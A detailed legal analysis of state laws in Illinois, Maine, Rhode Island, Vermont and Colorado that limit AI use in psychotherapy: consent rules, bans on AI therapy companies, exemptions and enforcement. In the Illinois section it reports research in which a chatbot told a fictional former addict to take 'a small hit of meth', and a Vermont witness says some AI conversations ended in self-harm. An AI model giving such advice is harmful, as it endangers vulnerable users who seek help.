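A therapist who records or transcribes a session and uses AI for supplementary support must first tell the client in writing that AI will be used and for what specific purpose. The client must then agree in writing, on paper or electronically, and may withdraw that agreement. The agreement doesn't count if the client only accepts general terms of use that mention AI among other things or closes a pop-up, or if the therapist obtains it by deception.

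The rule doesn't apply to a therapist who types up notes from memory and asks AI to tidy them, because nobody recorded or transcribed the session.

Section 25 makes all of a licensed professional's records confidential, whether or not they involve AI, and forbids disclosure except "as required" by the state's mental health confidentiality statute. Baker Donelson observes that the older statute permits many disclosures without requiring them, so the new wording may take away discretion that therapists used to have. It might also complicate sending notes to an AI vendor, if a court considered that a disclosure.

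### One session, four uses of AI

Suppose a clinical social worker uses software that transcribes each session, drafts the progress note, flags low mood and later texts the client an exercise.

Transcribing a session is lawful if the client has given the required consent. The act doesn't list transcription as supplementary support, but transcription is a step towards preparing a client's records, and the consent rule clearly implies that therapists may do it. Consent to transcription for note-taking doesn't cover the vendor's use of the recording for other purposes.

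Software may also draft the note, because the act lists therapy notes as an example of supplementary support. The social worker is responsible for any mistakes in it. But many progress notes end with a plan for the coming weeks. Software that writes this plan is generating a therapeutic recommendation, which the social worker must review and approve.

Using AI to flag low mood is unlawful because it means detecting an emotion or mental state. The client's consent and the social worker's review don't change that. Software that repeats the client's words "I've felt low all week" in a draft note is only recording a mood, but a tool that infers low mood from a flat voice is detecting one. Software that highlights every passage where the client sounds hopeless probably breaks the rule too, even if it uses only the transcript. By the same reasoning, a therapist isn't allowed to use AI as a second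 check for suicide risk, which some would consider its most valuable use.

It is unlawful for the software to choose the exercise and text it to the client. Choosing the exercise is an independent therapeutic decision, and sending it is therapeutic communication, which includes "therapeutic strategies, or interventions". If the text is part of a professional's treatment, the software's maker has only a weak argument that a client reading it at home is not in a "clinical or professional setting".

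The social worker could instead ask the software to suggest an exercise, then check it and send it personally. It is less clear whether the software may send an exercise that the social worker has already approved. The software would then resemble an email scheduler, and a court might accept that the social worker is the one communicating. That argument fails if the client can text back and the software answers.

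### Psychiatrists and out-of-state therapists

A psychiatrist could use all four functions without breaking section 20(b), because that section binds only a "licensed professional" and the act's definition of the term excludes physicians, including psychiatrists. The definition covers psychologists, social workers, counsellors, marriage and family therapists, certain addiction counsellors, music therapists, advanced practice psychiatric nurses and any other professional whom the state authorises to provide therapy, "except for a physician".

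The omission was deliberate. Morgan's first version included physicians, but a House committee amendment removed them, according to the Illinois General Assembly's bill history, which lists no reason.

Read literally, the omission also makes it unlawful for a psychiatrist to offer psychotherapy at all, because section 20(a) reserves therapy for licensed professionals. Legislators are very unlikely to have intended this. NASW-IL thanks the state medical society for its "crucial support", and a doctors' organisation would hardly have supported a ban on work its own members do. Legislators more plausibly meant to exempt physicians from the new rules and leave them under their existing medical licences. ATA Action has asked the legislature to state clearly that physicians may offer therapy.

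The gap does little to help chatbot companies. A company that puts a psychiatrist in charge of its app still has no "licensed professional" conducting the therapy. Even if a court treated physicians as exempt, the company would have to show that the psychiatrist, not the app, was providing the treatment.

The definition also requires an Illinois licence, which Baker Donelson warns could significantly affect telehealth. A counsellor licensed only in Wisconsin who treats someone in Chicago by video does not appear to qualify, even if neither of them uses AI.

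### Fines and complaints

The department may fine any person or company up to $10,000 per violation, which is more than Tennessee's maximum and less than Nevada's. It must hold a hearing first, and it sets the amount according to the degree of harm and the circumstances. The offender has 60 days to pay, and the department can enforce its order like a court judgment.

A counsellor in solo practice and a large technology company face the same maximum penalty. As in Nevada, the law doesn't specify what counts as a single violation. It gives users no right to sue, and it doesn't expressly authorize the department to order a product off the market.

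Treto told the Daily Herald that enforcement would depend on complaints, which his staff would investigate through their existing process for licensed and unlicensed practitioners. Complaints may be a poor way to detect AI therapy, because the conversations are private and a user who likes a chatbot has no reason to report it.

### Who wanted the law

The department, which enforces the act, describes it as a collaboration between itself, legislators and NASW-IL. The social workers' lobbyist was Kyle Hillman, who also appears in Nevada's legislative minutes as executive director of the association's chapter there. NASW-IL thanks the ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group, for its support.

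The department said it aimed to protect patients from "unregulated and unqualified AI products", protect children and protect the jobs of the state's mental health workers. The last aim gave the law's backers a reason besides safety to want a broad ban, though that doesn't make the safety argument wrong.

Aubrey reports in *Democratic lawmaker grows concerned with use of AI in health care* that Morgan gave a committee two main reasons in March 2025. He said the National Association of Social Workers was receiving more and more reports from people who hadn't realised they were talking to a chatbot during online sessions. A disclosure rule like Utah's would deal with that problem. He also argued that AI can't exercise ethical judgment, recognise a crisis or respond to a client's tone and body language, which is a stronger reason for a ban.

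Another supporter, Representative Barbara Hernandez, was as concerned about unlicensed people as about machines. In a statement from the Illinois House Democrats, she compared them to someone who pretends to have medical training and diagnoses a patient's stomach pain.

In the backers' best-known example, a chatbot recommended methamphetamine. The department cited a news report that an AI therapist had recommended "a small hit of meth" to a fictional former addict. NASW-IL wrote that a chatbot had told a journalist it was acceptable to take the drug before driving a cab. The Daily Herald attributes a similar finding, about a hypothetical addict, to researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. All three accounts probably come from the same research, which is good evidence that a chatbot can give appalling advice. But because the user was invented, it doesn't show how often real users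 are harmed.

The House passed the bill 105–0 in April, the Senate passed it 56–0 on 22 May, and the House accepted the Senate's changes 112–0, with one member voting present. The Illinois Senate's *Senate Transcript* (2025) shows that Senator Ram Villivalam introduced it as "guidelines for professionals who use artificial intelligence in their practice". He didn't mention the ban on companies. He said he knew of no opposition, and no senator asked a question.

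Before the governor signed the bill, Neil Parikh, a cofounder of Slingshot AI, which makes an AI product for mental health, told The Center Square that it would cut off about 1,500 people in Illinois. He said that some people have no insurance cover for therapy or must drive two hours to reach a therapist, and that the bill did nothing to help companies design safer systems. Hillman replied that an AI has no malpractice insurance and no licence to suspend. The act removes a service for which nobody is professionally accountable, but it doesn't provide therapists to replace it.

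Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told the Daily Herald that people would probably keep turning to chatbots for emotional support despite any such law, and called this "a very human thing to do".

### The 2026 research bill

In February 2026, Morgan filed a House bill to loosen the law. HB 5003 would exempt AI therapy in clinical research run or supervised by academic medical centres. The bill acknowledges that such research could expand access to treatment for "underserved populations". This is similar to Parikh's argument, although the bill separates university research from commercial products.

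To qualify for the exemption, a study would need an ethics board to approve it and review it at least once a year. The AI could only supplement the care that licensed professionals provide, and those professionals would have to be available to step in. The systems would also have to monitor conversations in real time for signs of crisis, which the current act probably forbids therapists from letting AI do. The exemption would expire on 1 January 2030, after the department reported on how it had worked.

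ATA Action supports the exemption but finds it paradoxical that patients could use an experimental product during a trial, then lose access once the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared it as safe and effective enough to sell. ATA Action says the FDA has cleared more than 20 prescription digital treatments since 2017, though not all are chatbots. The group proposed exempting every AI tool that the FDA has cleared or approved. As a fallback, it suggested allowing therapy that a licensed professional has "ordered or prescribed", and letting therapists use cleared products that talk to clients. The fallback would not cover physicians' prescriptions unless legislators also changed the definition of a licensed professional.

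The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 5003* (2026) records that the House health licensing committee cancelled its hearing on 27 March. The bill went back to the Rules Committee the same day, without a vote.

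## Maine and Rhode Island: two adaptations of the Illinois law

Maine and Rhode Island both copied the Illinois ban on offering therapy that no licensed professional conducts. Maine moved enforcement to its consumer protection law and required therapists to tell clients more about their data. Rhode Island gave therapists much more freedom to use AI and set no fine for violating the ban.

### How Maine split its bill in two

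Maine's LD 2082 began as a near copy of the Illinois act. The Maine Legislature's *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), as first printed in January 2026, covered companies and therapists in a single section. It would have let the Department of Professional and Financial Regulation fine either up to $10,000 per violation.

The department licenses people, not products, and its deputy commissioner wrote in *Testimony of Kristina Lunner* (2026) that it had no jurisdiction over the technology itself and had told the bill's sponsor, Representative Amy Kuhn, so. Kuhn rewrote the bill before its hearing on 17 February. She put the rules for therapists into the separate statutes that govern each profession, where the profession's own board can enforce them, and the ban on offering AI therapy into a new section of the state's commerce laws, 10 MRSA §1500-EE.

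Kuhn told the committee that it could pass either part of LD 2082 without the other (*Testimony of Representative Amy D. Kuhn introducing LD 2082*, 2026). She also warned that no court had tested restrictions on therapy apps against the First Amendment. The committee kept both parts, and Governor Janet Mills signed the bill on 13 April 2026.

The Maine Legislature lists seven new sections for the licensing statutes, covering nurses, osteopathic physicians, other physicians, psychologists, alcohol and drug counsellors, social workers, and counselling professionals, who include marriage and family therapists. Because the list includes physicians, Maine avoids the gap that Illinois left for psychiatrists.

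Lunner's testimony explains some of the numbering. Kuhn's draft gave the physicians' rules a section number already used for a ban on conversion therapy for minors, and it put the social workers' rules in the drug counsellors' statute. The final law uses the medical board's suggested number, 3300-J, and has separate sections for social workers and drug counsellors.

The medical board's more serious objection was to a provision in the draft that allowed licensees to "provide therapy or psychotherapy services through the use" of AI, within the scope of their licence and the bill's restrictions. A psychologist could have cited it to defend handing sessions over to a chatbot. The board wanted the permission to cover only administrative and supplementary support. Legislators seem to have agreed, since the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the enacted version in those terms.

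Lunner thanked Kuhn for not requiring the boards to write regulations, since they "are not experts in this technology" and would probably have to rely on standards from national professional bodies. Maine's boards can therefore discipline a therapist for misusing AI without having to define misuse in advance.

### What Maine's therapists must tell clients

Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) lists three things that Maine therapists may not let AI do: make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or produce recommendations and treatment plans without the therapist's review. Illinois also prohibits using AI to detect emotions or mental states, but the printed Maine bill had already left this out. A psychologist in Maine may therefore be able to use software that flags signs of low mood in a transcript, if the client has consented and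 the psychologist decides how to respond.

As in Illinois, a therapist in Maine must tell the client in writing that AI will be used, and for what purpose, before using it on a recorded or transcribed session. Maine also requires the therapist to explain how the session data will be stored and retained, whether it will be used to train AI, and how the therapist or vendor will delete it when therapy ends. Few therapists will know these details themselves, so most will have to ask their software vendors.

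Sweetser, a mental health provider with several centres in Maine, already uses software called Eleos. Sweetser's chief program officer, Kristie Worster, told the Sun Journal that Eleos transcribes conversations without recording them or storing the data, and that it lets therapists look at clients instead of typing. Maine's rule covers transcription as well as recording, so Sweetser still has to explain the transcription to clients and get their consent.

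It is less clear whether a therapist needs consent to use AI on notes typed from memory. Kuhn told the committee that clients would have to agree to any supplementary support, in writing or aloud. Manatt Health mentions consent only for recorded or transcribed sessions, which is also the Illinois rule. BillTrack50's *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a machine-written summary, says that therapists can't refuse to treat clients who decline the use of AI.

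The Maine Psychological Association opposed the bill. Its president, Stacy Whitcomb-Smith, argued that psychologists already follow a national code of ethics and that limits on AI could worsen staff shortages and hold back useful tools for assessment and diagnosis. The law does allow some of those tools, since psychologists may use AI-drafted recommendations that they have reviewed and approved. The code of ethics also doesn't restrain app companies that employ no psychologists.

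### Maine's ban on AI therapy apps

Kuhn said the second part of the bill was about therapy apps. Her examples included Ash, which describes itself as "an AI built for mental health and emotional support", and My Pocket Therapist, which lets users choose from at least ten kinds of therapy. She acknowledged that some people use such apps because they can't find or afford a therapist, but argued that someone in crisis at night would do better to call the 988 crisis line. She said a safe app overseen by clinicians might exist one day but "does not exist today".

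Maine House Democrats claimed in a press release, *Kuhn presents measure to clarify how AI can be used*, that the measure would stop chatbots such as ChatGPT from replacing in-person therapists. But as in Illinois, the ban probably doesn't cover a general-purpose chatbot merely because a user confides in it.

Maine already had a law against using a chatbot in trade in a way that could mislead consumers into thinking they are dealing with a human. According to the law firm Orrick, that law has been in force since September 2025. A company can comply with it by posting a clear notice. If the company's app offers therapy, the new section also requires a licensed professional to provide the therapy.

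Illinois exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials. Maine's printed bill exempted none of these, although it counted certified peer support specialists and recovery coaches as licensed professionals. The Maine Hospital Association's *Legislative Wrap Up* (2026), which summarises the enacted law, mentions only an exception for research. If the enacted law has no self-help exception, the maker of a meditation or mood-tracking app has to argue that its product isn't therapy.

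The research exception covers an AI intervention used only in a study that follows the federal rules protecting human subjects. Illinois legislators proposed a similar exception in 2026 but didn't pass it.

Summaries of the law differ on a second exception, which in the printed bill covered AI interventions that the federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services authorises or pays for, including in pilot programmes. Betsy Sweet, speaking for six nonprofit providers that serve most of the Mainers who receive behavioural health care, supported the bill but asked the committee to remove or narrow this exception. She feared it could "open a wide door for AI therapy" for people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for those with low incomes.

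Orrick still lists the exception, but MHA and BillTrack50 mention only research, so legislators probably removed it. Orrick's entry also gives an effective date of 14 July 2026, which suggests that the firm didn't fully update the entry. MHA and Manatt Health both give 29 July, which is consistent with the session ending on 29 April, because ordinary laws in Maine take effect 90 days after the legislature adjourns.

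### Who can act against a company in Maine

The printed bill set a $10,000 fine, which the Sun Journal was still reporting after the hearing, but the new section relies on the Maine Unfair Trade Practices Act instead. Maine's older chatbot law relies on the same act. Under that law, according to the law firm Verrill (2025), the attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, and consumers can sue. If those terms also apply to the new section, an app company in Maine risks a much smaller fine than one in Illinois, but its customers can sue it.

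According to BillTrack50, clients may also sue over harm that AI causes in therapy, and therapists are responsible for what their AI does. The Maine Legislature's *Fiscal Note* on the final version of the bill predicted that the law would lead to a minimal number of new civil suits.

### Rhode Island lets AI talk to established clients

Rhode Island's S 2197 repeats the Illinois ban on companies almost word for word, and its House companion, H 7349, has the same operative text. They differ more from the Illinois law in their definitions and rules for therapists.

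Rhode Island removed "improve" from the definition of therapy, leaving only services that diagnose or treat. An app that promises better sleep or a calmer commute is therefore easier to defend there than in Illinois, but a conversation meant to treat depression is still therapy.

The act also replaces the Illinois list of professions with a general test of whether someone holds a state licence, credential or certification to provide therapy. The test doesn't exclude physicians. But the credential must come from Rhode Island, so out-of-state therapists who see clients by video seem to have the same problem as in Illinois.

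Rhode Island's most important change is to the rule on what AI may say to clients. Illinois forbids therapists to let AI engage in any therapeutic communication. Rhode Island forbids it only "without an established relationship", in which the therapist has agreed to diagnose and treat the patient and the patient has consented, even if they have never met in person. The provision is badly worded, but it probably means that a psychologist may let a chatbot talk to an existing client between appointments.

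The definitions complicate that reading because they limit "permitted use" of AI to administrative and supplementary support, neither of which can include therapeutic communication. But the term "permitted use" never appears in the act's operative rules. If a court had to choose, it would probably follow the specific rule on established relationships over the definitions, since otherwise that rule's wording would have no effect.

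Suppose a social worker's software texts an exercise to a client and discusses it when the client replies. In Illinois this is unlawful even if the social worker chose the exercise. In Rhode Island it is probably lawful if the social worker chose the exercise and the client has consented. The software may not choose the exercise, because Rhode Island's act still bans AI from making independent therapeutic decisions.

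Rhode Island also says AI may not "determine" recommendations or treatment plans. Illinois lets AI generate them if a professional reviews and approves them. Rhode Island has no such exception, but a program that drafts a plan for a therapist to accept or reject arguably hasn't determined the plan. Like Maine, Rhode Island doesn't ban AI from detecting emotions. It also lets AI analyse data to track a client's progress, without Illinois's requirement that the data be anonymised.

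Rhode Island makes the therapist responsible for "clinical judgement and reasonable therapeutic oversight", but not for the design, algorithms or outputs of the vendor's software. Illinois makes therapists fully responsible for all outputs. Rhode Island's rule is fairer to a therapist who can't inspect the software, but the act doesn't make the vendor responsible instead, so an injured client would have to rely on other law, such as negligence or product liability.

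### A narrow consent rule and two new exemptions

Illinois requires written consent before AI provides supplementary support using any recorded or transcribed session. Rhode Island's rule applies only when the AI is a companion for mental health or emotional support, or when its designers meant it to simulate attachment, bonding or dependency, so it doesn't cover ordinary transcription software. Moen describes the rule as covering AI on recorded sessions generally, which is broader than the text. Manatt Health lists a Rhode Island requirement that health care providers notify patients when AI records or documents a visit, but a patient can be notified without consenting.

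The narrow rule is odd because it sets conditions for using the riskiest products but doesn't ban them. A therapist could apparently use a companion chatbot that encourages emotional dependency if the client consented in writing and the other limits were met.

Another new clause lets therapists discuss a client's own use of AI and offer guidance, but they must explain the software's limits and risks, monitor the client's safety and intervene if necessary. The clause therefore expressly allows Rhode Island therapists to go over a client's chatbot transcript, which may be unlawful in Nevada.

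Rhode Island kept the three Illinois exemptions, extended the one for peer support to cover people recovering from gambling, and added two more. The first new exemption covers AI tools that the FDA, or another federal agency responsible for approving health care AI, has reviewed and cleared. A company could therefore offer a cleared chatbot directly to the public without a therapist. ATA Action, the telemedicine lobby, has asked Illinois for nearly the same exemption. The second covers research that a health care facility's ethics board has approved, which may leave out studies that only a university's board has reviewed.

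### A ban without a fine

S 2197 took effect immediately, on 22 June 2026, as Manatt Health confirms. The state's Executive Office of Health and Human Services may investigate any suspected violation and write regulations. But the act penalizes only breaches of confidentiality, using the penalties in an existing health privacy statute. It sets no fine for companies that offer AI therapy, and it doesn't expressly let users sue.

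The office could try to add a fine by regulation, but the act gives it only a general power to carry out the law's intent. A company would therefore have good grounds to challenge a penalty that legislators never authorised. The attorney general might instead rely on the state's general consumer protection law. A therapist who breaks the rules faces a greater risk, because a licensing board may treat the violation as misconduct.

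| | Illinois | Maine | Rhode Island |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | Outside the definition of a licensed professional | Covered | Covered if state-licensed to provide therapy |
| AI that talks therapeutically with clients | Banned | Banned | Allowed within an established, consented relationship |
| AI that detects emotions | Banned | No specific ban | No specific ban |
| Notice about storage, training and deletion of data | Not required | Required for recorded or transcribed sessions | Not required |
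| Self-help exemption | Yes | Apparently none | Yes |
| Research exemption | Proposed in 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Exemption for FDA-cleared tools | No | Apparently none | Yes |
| Enforcement against companies | Department fines of up to $10,000 | Consumer protection law, including suits by consumers | Investigation, with no stated fine |

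## Vermont: a ban on companies, with lawsuits by users and room for research

Vermont's Act 156 bans companies from offering mental health services unless a professional provides them, much as the laws of Illinois, Maine and Rhode Island do. It differs from those laws mainly in its definition of a professional and in how little it regulates therapists' use of AI. Governor Phil Scott signed it on 17 June 2026, and it took effect the same day. Its stated purpose is to protect people seeking mental health services from "psychological harm, including death by suicide", by ensuring that professionals, not AI systems acting independently, deliver those services.

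### Who may provide a service

The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) bars a "corporation or entity" from providing, advertising or otherwise offering mental health services to the public, with or without AI. The ban does not apply if a mental health professional provides the services or if they are part of an approved research study.

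Unlike Illinois's ban, Vermont's doesn't cover individuals. It may therefore not apply to a programmer who publishes a free therapy chatbot under her own name, unless a court treats a one-person project as an "entity", a word the act doesn't define.

The act's list of professionals includes physicians, psychiatric nurses, psychologists, social workers, counsellors, and marriage and family therapists. It also includes certified peer support providers and psychotherapists who have no licence but appear on a state roster. A company that offers video sessions with rostered, unlicensed psychotherapists can operate in Vermont but would break the law in Illinois, which reserves therapy for licensed professionals.

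The list ends with "any other professional who provides mental health services", which is circular. A coach with no state credential probably doesn't count, because the definition opens by requiring that the person be "licensed, certified, or rostered", though a wellness company might argue that its coaches qualify under the circular wording. Software can't count either, because a professional must be an "individual".

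### What counts as a mental health service

The act covers services that diagnose, treat or address a person's mental or behavioural health "through therapeutic communications and therapeutic decisions". Therapeutic communication includes clinical guidance, interventions, and reassurance or empathy offered as clinical support. A therapeutic decision is the "final clinical determination" about a diagnosis, or about choosing, changing or ending treatment.

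The "and" in that definition could matter a great deal, because an app might have to both communicate and make decisions to be covered. An app that holds nightly conversations to treat depression, picks exercises for the user and replaces those that don't help does both. Its maker might reply that software never makes a "clinical" determination, but a court that accepted this would exempt every chatbot and defeat the act's purpose. An app that only listens and consoles has a better defence, because it doesn't choose any treatment. But it could respond dangerously to a suicidal user, which is the harm that the purpose clause names.

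Vermont's act lacks the self-help exemption found in the Illinois and Rhode Island laws, but a publisher of recorded meditations has little need of it because a recording makes no decisions. General-purpose chatbots are probably outside the ban, as in Illinois. According to Seven Days, a Vermont newspaper, legislators chose to regulate AI more broadly rather than mention chatbots explicitly.

### Approved research

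A company may offer AI therapy without a professional if the service is part of a study approved by a privacy board or an institutional review board, a committee that reviews the ethics of research on people. The act doesn't require the company to work with a university or hospital. It also doesn't require a clinician to be available to step in, as the Illinois research bill would.

The act's research exception oddly defines approval by citing a federal health privacy rule, which covers when researchers may use patients' health information without their permission. Read literally, the exception applies if either an ethics board or a privacy board approves the study. A privacy board judges a study's effect on privacy, not whether a chatbot is safe for someone with severe depression. Other federal rules may still require a full ethics review, for instance when the government funds the study.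 Maine's exception avoids the problem by citing the federal rules that protect human subjects.

### What therapists may do with AI

Professionals may use AI tools that comply with the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main federal health privacy law. They must stay within their scope of practice and must review and approve "any mental health services". For example, a psychologist can have AI draft a treatment plan and then correct the draft. The allowance doesn't cover pasting session notes into a consumer chatbot without HIPAA protections.

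The act doesn't specify when the review must happen. The Vermont Senate's *H.816* (2026), a draft amendment by Senators Hashim and Lyons from early May, would have required a professional to approve AI output before it reached the client, but the Senate passed different wording. A therapist who lets a chatbot talk to clients and reads the transcripts each morning could argue that this is enough review, although it is hard to approve a message that the client has already read. Illinois law is clearer because it bars therapists from letting AI communicate therapeutically with clients.

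The allowance also covers software that the FDA has authorised, cleared or approved, provided that a professional prescribes or recommends it. The option to recommend helps social workers and psychologists, most of whom can't prescribe. Such products typically run on a patient's phone with no clinician reading each exchange, so the recommendation is probably all the approval that the act requires. Rhode Island's exemption is more permissive because it doesn't require a professional's involvement.

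On its face, this part of the act protects the professional who uses the software, not the company that sells it. A court would probably extend the permission to the company too, because the permission would be useless if nobody could lawfully supply the software.

The act is less clear about what therapists are forbidden to do. It makes it unprofessional conduct to engage in "the prohibited use of artificial intelligence" under the new section, but the only express prohibition in that section applies to corporations and entities. A licensing board would have to infer that because the section permits reviewed use, it prohibits unreviewed use. That inference is reasonable but an uncertain basis for taking away someone's licence. Seven Days reported that the measure would prohibit therapists from relying on AI to make therapeutic decisions, which is closer to what legislators wanted than to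 the act's wording.

### From a claims ban to a service ban

An earlier version of the bill had detailed rules for therapists, and their removal left the gap. Representative Daisy Berbeco, the bill's lead sponsor, told VTDigger, a Vermont news site, that clinicians were already using AI and were unclear about when they should. *H.816*, a side-by-side summary by the Vermont General Assembly's lawyers, shows how differently the two chambers approached the subject. The table adds the final act to that comparison.

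| | House version, March | Senate version, May | Final act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for companies | No services that represent AI as providing therapy | No services unless a professional provides them | Senate rule, with an exception for research |
| Who must obey that rule | Persons, corporations and other entities | Corporations and entities | Corporations and entities |
| Rules for therapists | Lists of permitted and prohibited uses; consent to AI recording | May use HIPAA-compliant tools if they review and approve services | Senate rule, plus FDA-authorised products |
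| Exemptions for religious counselling, uncertified peer support and self-help | Yes | No | No |
| Stated penalty | None | $10,000 per violation | None |
| Report on therapists' use of AI | None | From the licensing office and the medical board | From the Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council |

The House's rule for companies had a serious flaw. Its version, which the Vermont General Assembly reprints alongside the final one, defined mental health services as services "provided by a mental health professional". A company whose app involved no professional could have argued that it wasn't offering mental health services and that the rule therefore didn't limit what it said about its AI.

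The technology industry later asked for similar wording. In a letter of 4 May, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) complained that the Senate's definitions could cover wellness apps and emotional support from general-purpose AI. It proposed Nevada's definition, which is limited to care supplied by a mental health provider. That limit does little harm in Nevada, where the test is whether a human doing the AI's work would be practising a profession. In Vermont it would have made the ban ineffective, because the ban would have applied only to services that a professional already provided.

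Legislators addressed CCIA's complaint without adopting its definition. The Senate had counted "any advice related to diagnosis, treatment, or recovery" as therapeutic communication. A draft by the Vermont House Committee on Health Care (2026) changed this to "clinical advice" and changed "emotional support" to "clinical support", and the final act keeps both changes. That draft still contained the Senate's broader definition of mental health services, so the requirement of communications "and" decisions probably came from the conference committee that the two chambers appointed to settle their differences.

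### Why legislators turned from therapists to companies

As introduced, the bill would have stopped therapists from using AI to make therapeutic decisions, interact directly with clients, generate treatment plans or detect emotions. The Vermont Psychological Association opposed it in a February letter, *H. 814, H.816, H.644* (2026). The psychologists argued that the danger lay in the "absence of a professional, not the presence of the software". They warned that a ban on detecting mental states could rule out standard psychological tests and communication aids for people who can't speak. They also said the bill targeted clinicians rather than technology companies, but this was an overstatement because the bill's ban on certain claims already covered corporations.

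Stephanie Winters, speaking for the state's medical society and its psychiatrists, asked for narrower changes. In *H.816* (Winters, 2026), she pointed out that many clinical systems draft treatment plans or estimate suicide risk for a clinician to check. She proposed forbidding AI only from doing such work "independently". The House agreed and also dropped the rule against detecting emotions. It adopted her definition of a therapeutic decision almost word for word, and most of that definition remains in the act.

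The same medical society then made a more drastic proposal to the Senate. Barnard (2026), in *H.816*, recommended applying the ban only to companies that offer autonomous chatbots and deleting the rules for professionals. Jessa Barnard argued that the House's lists left it unclear when AI could support clinical decisions and would hold a psychologist to different rules from other clinicians in the same practice. Because the House version treated violations as consumer protection cases, clients could also have sued a therapist over a matter that a licensing board would normally handle.

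The service ban came from the social workers. On 9 April, the Vermont Chapter of the National Association of Social Workers offered a short replacement bill, *Proposed Amendment to H.816* (2026), that prohibited AI mental health services "without the involvement of a licensed mental health professional". The Senate copied the bill's purpose clause, including the reference to suicide, and its $10,000 penalty. It made the ban stricter by requiring a professional to provide the service, not merely be involved.

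The chapter's director, Lynn Currier, argued for a ban in *H. 816 An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (Currier, 2026). She said that AI therapy was at best unlicensed practice and that some conversations had ended in self-harm or suicide, though she gave no figures and named no cases. She also said that a system which had learned that depressed people cut themselves would recommend cutting. That is doubtful, because developers train chatbots specifically not to repeat such patterns, though the training sometimes fails. Her argument about responsibility is stronger, since an AI has no duty to warn anyone of a threat, doesn't have to report child abuse and can't help to get a patient into hospital. She acknowledged that the country needs more mental health care than is available, and called the evidence for these tools hopeful but insufficient.

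Currier told VTDigger that a "wellness" label shouldn't protect a product that gives diagnoses. The final act is consistent with her view because its definition depends on what the service does.

The allowance for FDA-authorised products follows a request from the psychologists. In *H.816*, Barnett (2026) asked the Senate to exempt digital treatments that the FDA had cleared and that patients used under a licensed professional's supervision. Barnett argued that these treatments could help people in rural areas between appointments. The Senate left this exemption out. In May, ATA Action, the telemedicine lobby, asked the House for a wider exemption that did not require supervision. The final text is closer to the psychologists' proposal.

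The Vermont General Assembly's witness list includes professional associations, a local mental health provider, a national mental health group and state officials. It doesn't include any company that makes therapy chatbots, or anyone who testified as a user of one. The conference committee backed its version unanimously, and both chambers passed it in late May on voice votes without opposition, according to Seven Days.

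### Lawsuits and penalties

A company that breaks the ban violates Vermont's Consumer Protection Act. The attorney general can investigate and sue, and "private parties" have the same rights as they have under that act. The House version already allowed private suits, although the side-by-side summary mentions only the attorney general.

ATA Action objected that private suits would expose well-meaning companies to large liabilities under "nebulous standards" and wanted the attorney general alone to enforce the law. Legislators kept the private suits, but the Hashim and Lyons draft removed unlicensed individuals from the liability provision. According to Citizen Portal's *Senate narrows private right of action in H.816 on AI use* (2026), a machine-written summary of the floor debate, the change was meant to protect parents and others who consult AI for information.

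The Consumer Protection Act lets consumers seek damages, legal fees and a court order against the company. It also allows extra damages of up to three times what the consumer paid, so users of a free app can't get any. Unlike Tennessee's consumer act, it doesn't limit private claims to losses of money or property, so a user whose depression worsened has a better chance in Vermont. Act 156 preserves every other legal remedy, so the family of someone who died could also bring a negligence or wrongful death claim. They could cite the purpose clause as evidence that the legislature foresaw the danger.

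Removing the $10,000 penalty probably changed less than it seems to, because the Consumer Protection Act, from which the Senate had taken the figure, already allows civil penalties of up to that amount. Without that provision, a court has more freedom to impose a smaller penalty.

### The report due in January 2027

Legislators removed the detailed rules for therapists and instead required the state's Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council to report on how to regulate mental health professionals' use of AI and recommend any legislation. The report is due by 15 January 2027 to the House and Senate committees responsible for health and for government operations.

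The Senate had assigned this work to the Office of Professional Regulation, which licenses most of the professions involved, and to the Board of Medical Practice. Barnard suggested using the council instead. Another bill, H.814, would already have asked the council for guidance on generative AI in regulated professions. The final act followed her suggestion and gave the heads of both licensing bodies seats on the council. The council doesn't have to examine the ban on companies, the research exception or how well private lawsuits are working.

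## Colorado: limits on therapists and on advertising

Colorado's legislators moved from banning companies to regulating therapists, the reverse of Vermont's. House Bill 26-1195 began with a service ban much like Illinois's, but a Senate committee removed the ban six days before the legislature's final vote. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on 3 June 2026, and it took effect on 12 August. The act limits what therapists may do with AI and forbids three kinds of claim about AI systems, but it doesn't ban companies from offering AI therapy chatbots.

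### When AI may talk to a client

The limits cover everyone the state permits to provide psychotherapy, including registered "unlicensed psychotherapists", a category Colorado law recognises. They also seem to cover psychiatrists, whom the Illinois law leaves out. But the act's disciplinary clause applies only to people who hold a credential under the statute for the mental health professions, so the medical board would need its own grounds to discipline a psychiatrist.

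A therapist may let AI communicate therapeutically with a client only in "synchronous, real-time interaction" between all three. The Colorado General Assembly defined "synchronous" as simultaneous interaction with "active participation" between client and therapist. For example, if a client wants to practise confronting her father, her psychologist may have a chatbot play him during a session and interrupt to discuss how it is going. A psychologist who silently watches the exchange from another room probably breaks the rule, because watching isn't active participation.

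Illinois would forbid the exercise even if the psychologist took part. Rhode Island probably lets an established client talk to the chatbot alone between appointments, but Colorado doesn't. Colorado's permission is of limited use as a result, because much of the appeal of these chatbots is that they are available when the therapist isn't.

Colorado defines therapeutic communication more narrowly than Illinois. The interaction must meet the state's existing definition of psychotherapy, which Section 12-245-202 of the Colorado Revised Statutes describes as following a "planned procedure of intervention". A clinic whose AI receptionist consoles a distressed client could therefore argue that a single comforting reply isn't psychotherapy. The act also excludes general wellness education from therapeutic communication.

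AI may draft treatment plans and therapeutic recommendations if the therapist reviews and approves them, though the review doesn't have to be in real time. Another clause bars therapists from using AI to "provide, direct, or guide" psychotherapy or diagnosis, but it exempts any use that complies with the rules on communication and review. A psychologist may therefore be able to consider a diagnosis that software suggests, as long as the software doesn't discuss it alone with the client.

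Therapists may also use AI for administrative and supplementary support if they take responsibility for reviewing its output. Supplementary support includes mood scales, intake questionnaires and sleep tracking. Training programmes may use AI, for instance to simulate clients for students. Therapists may also help test AI systems in research that a federally registered ethics board oversees.

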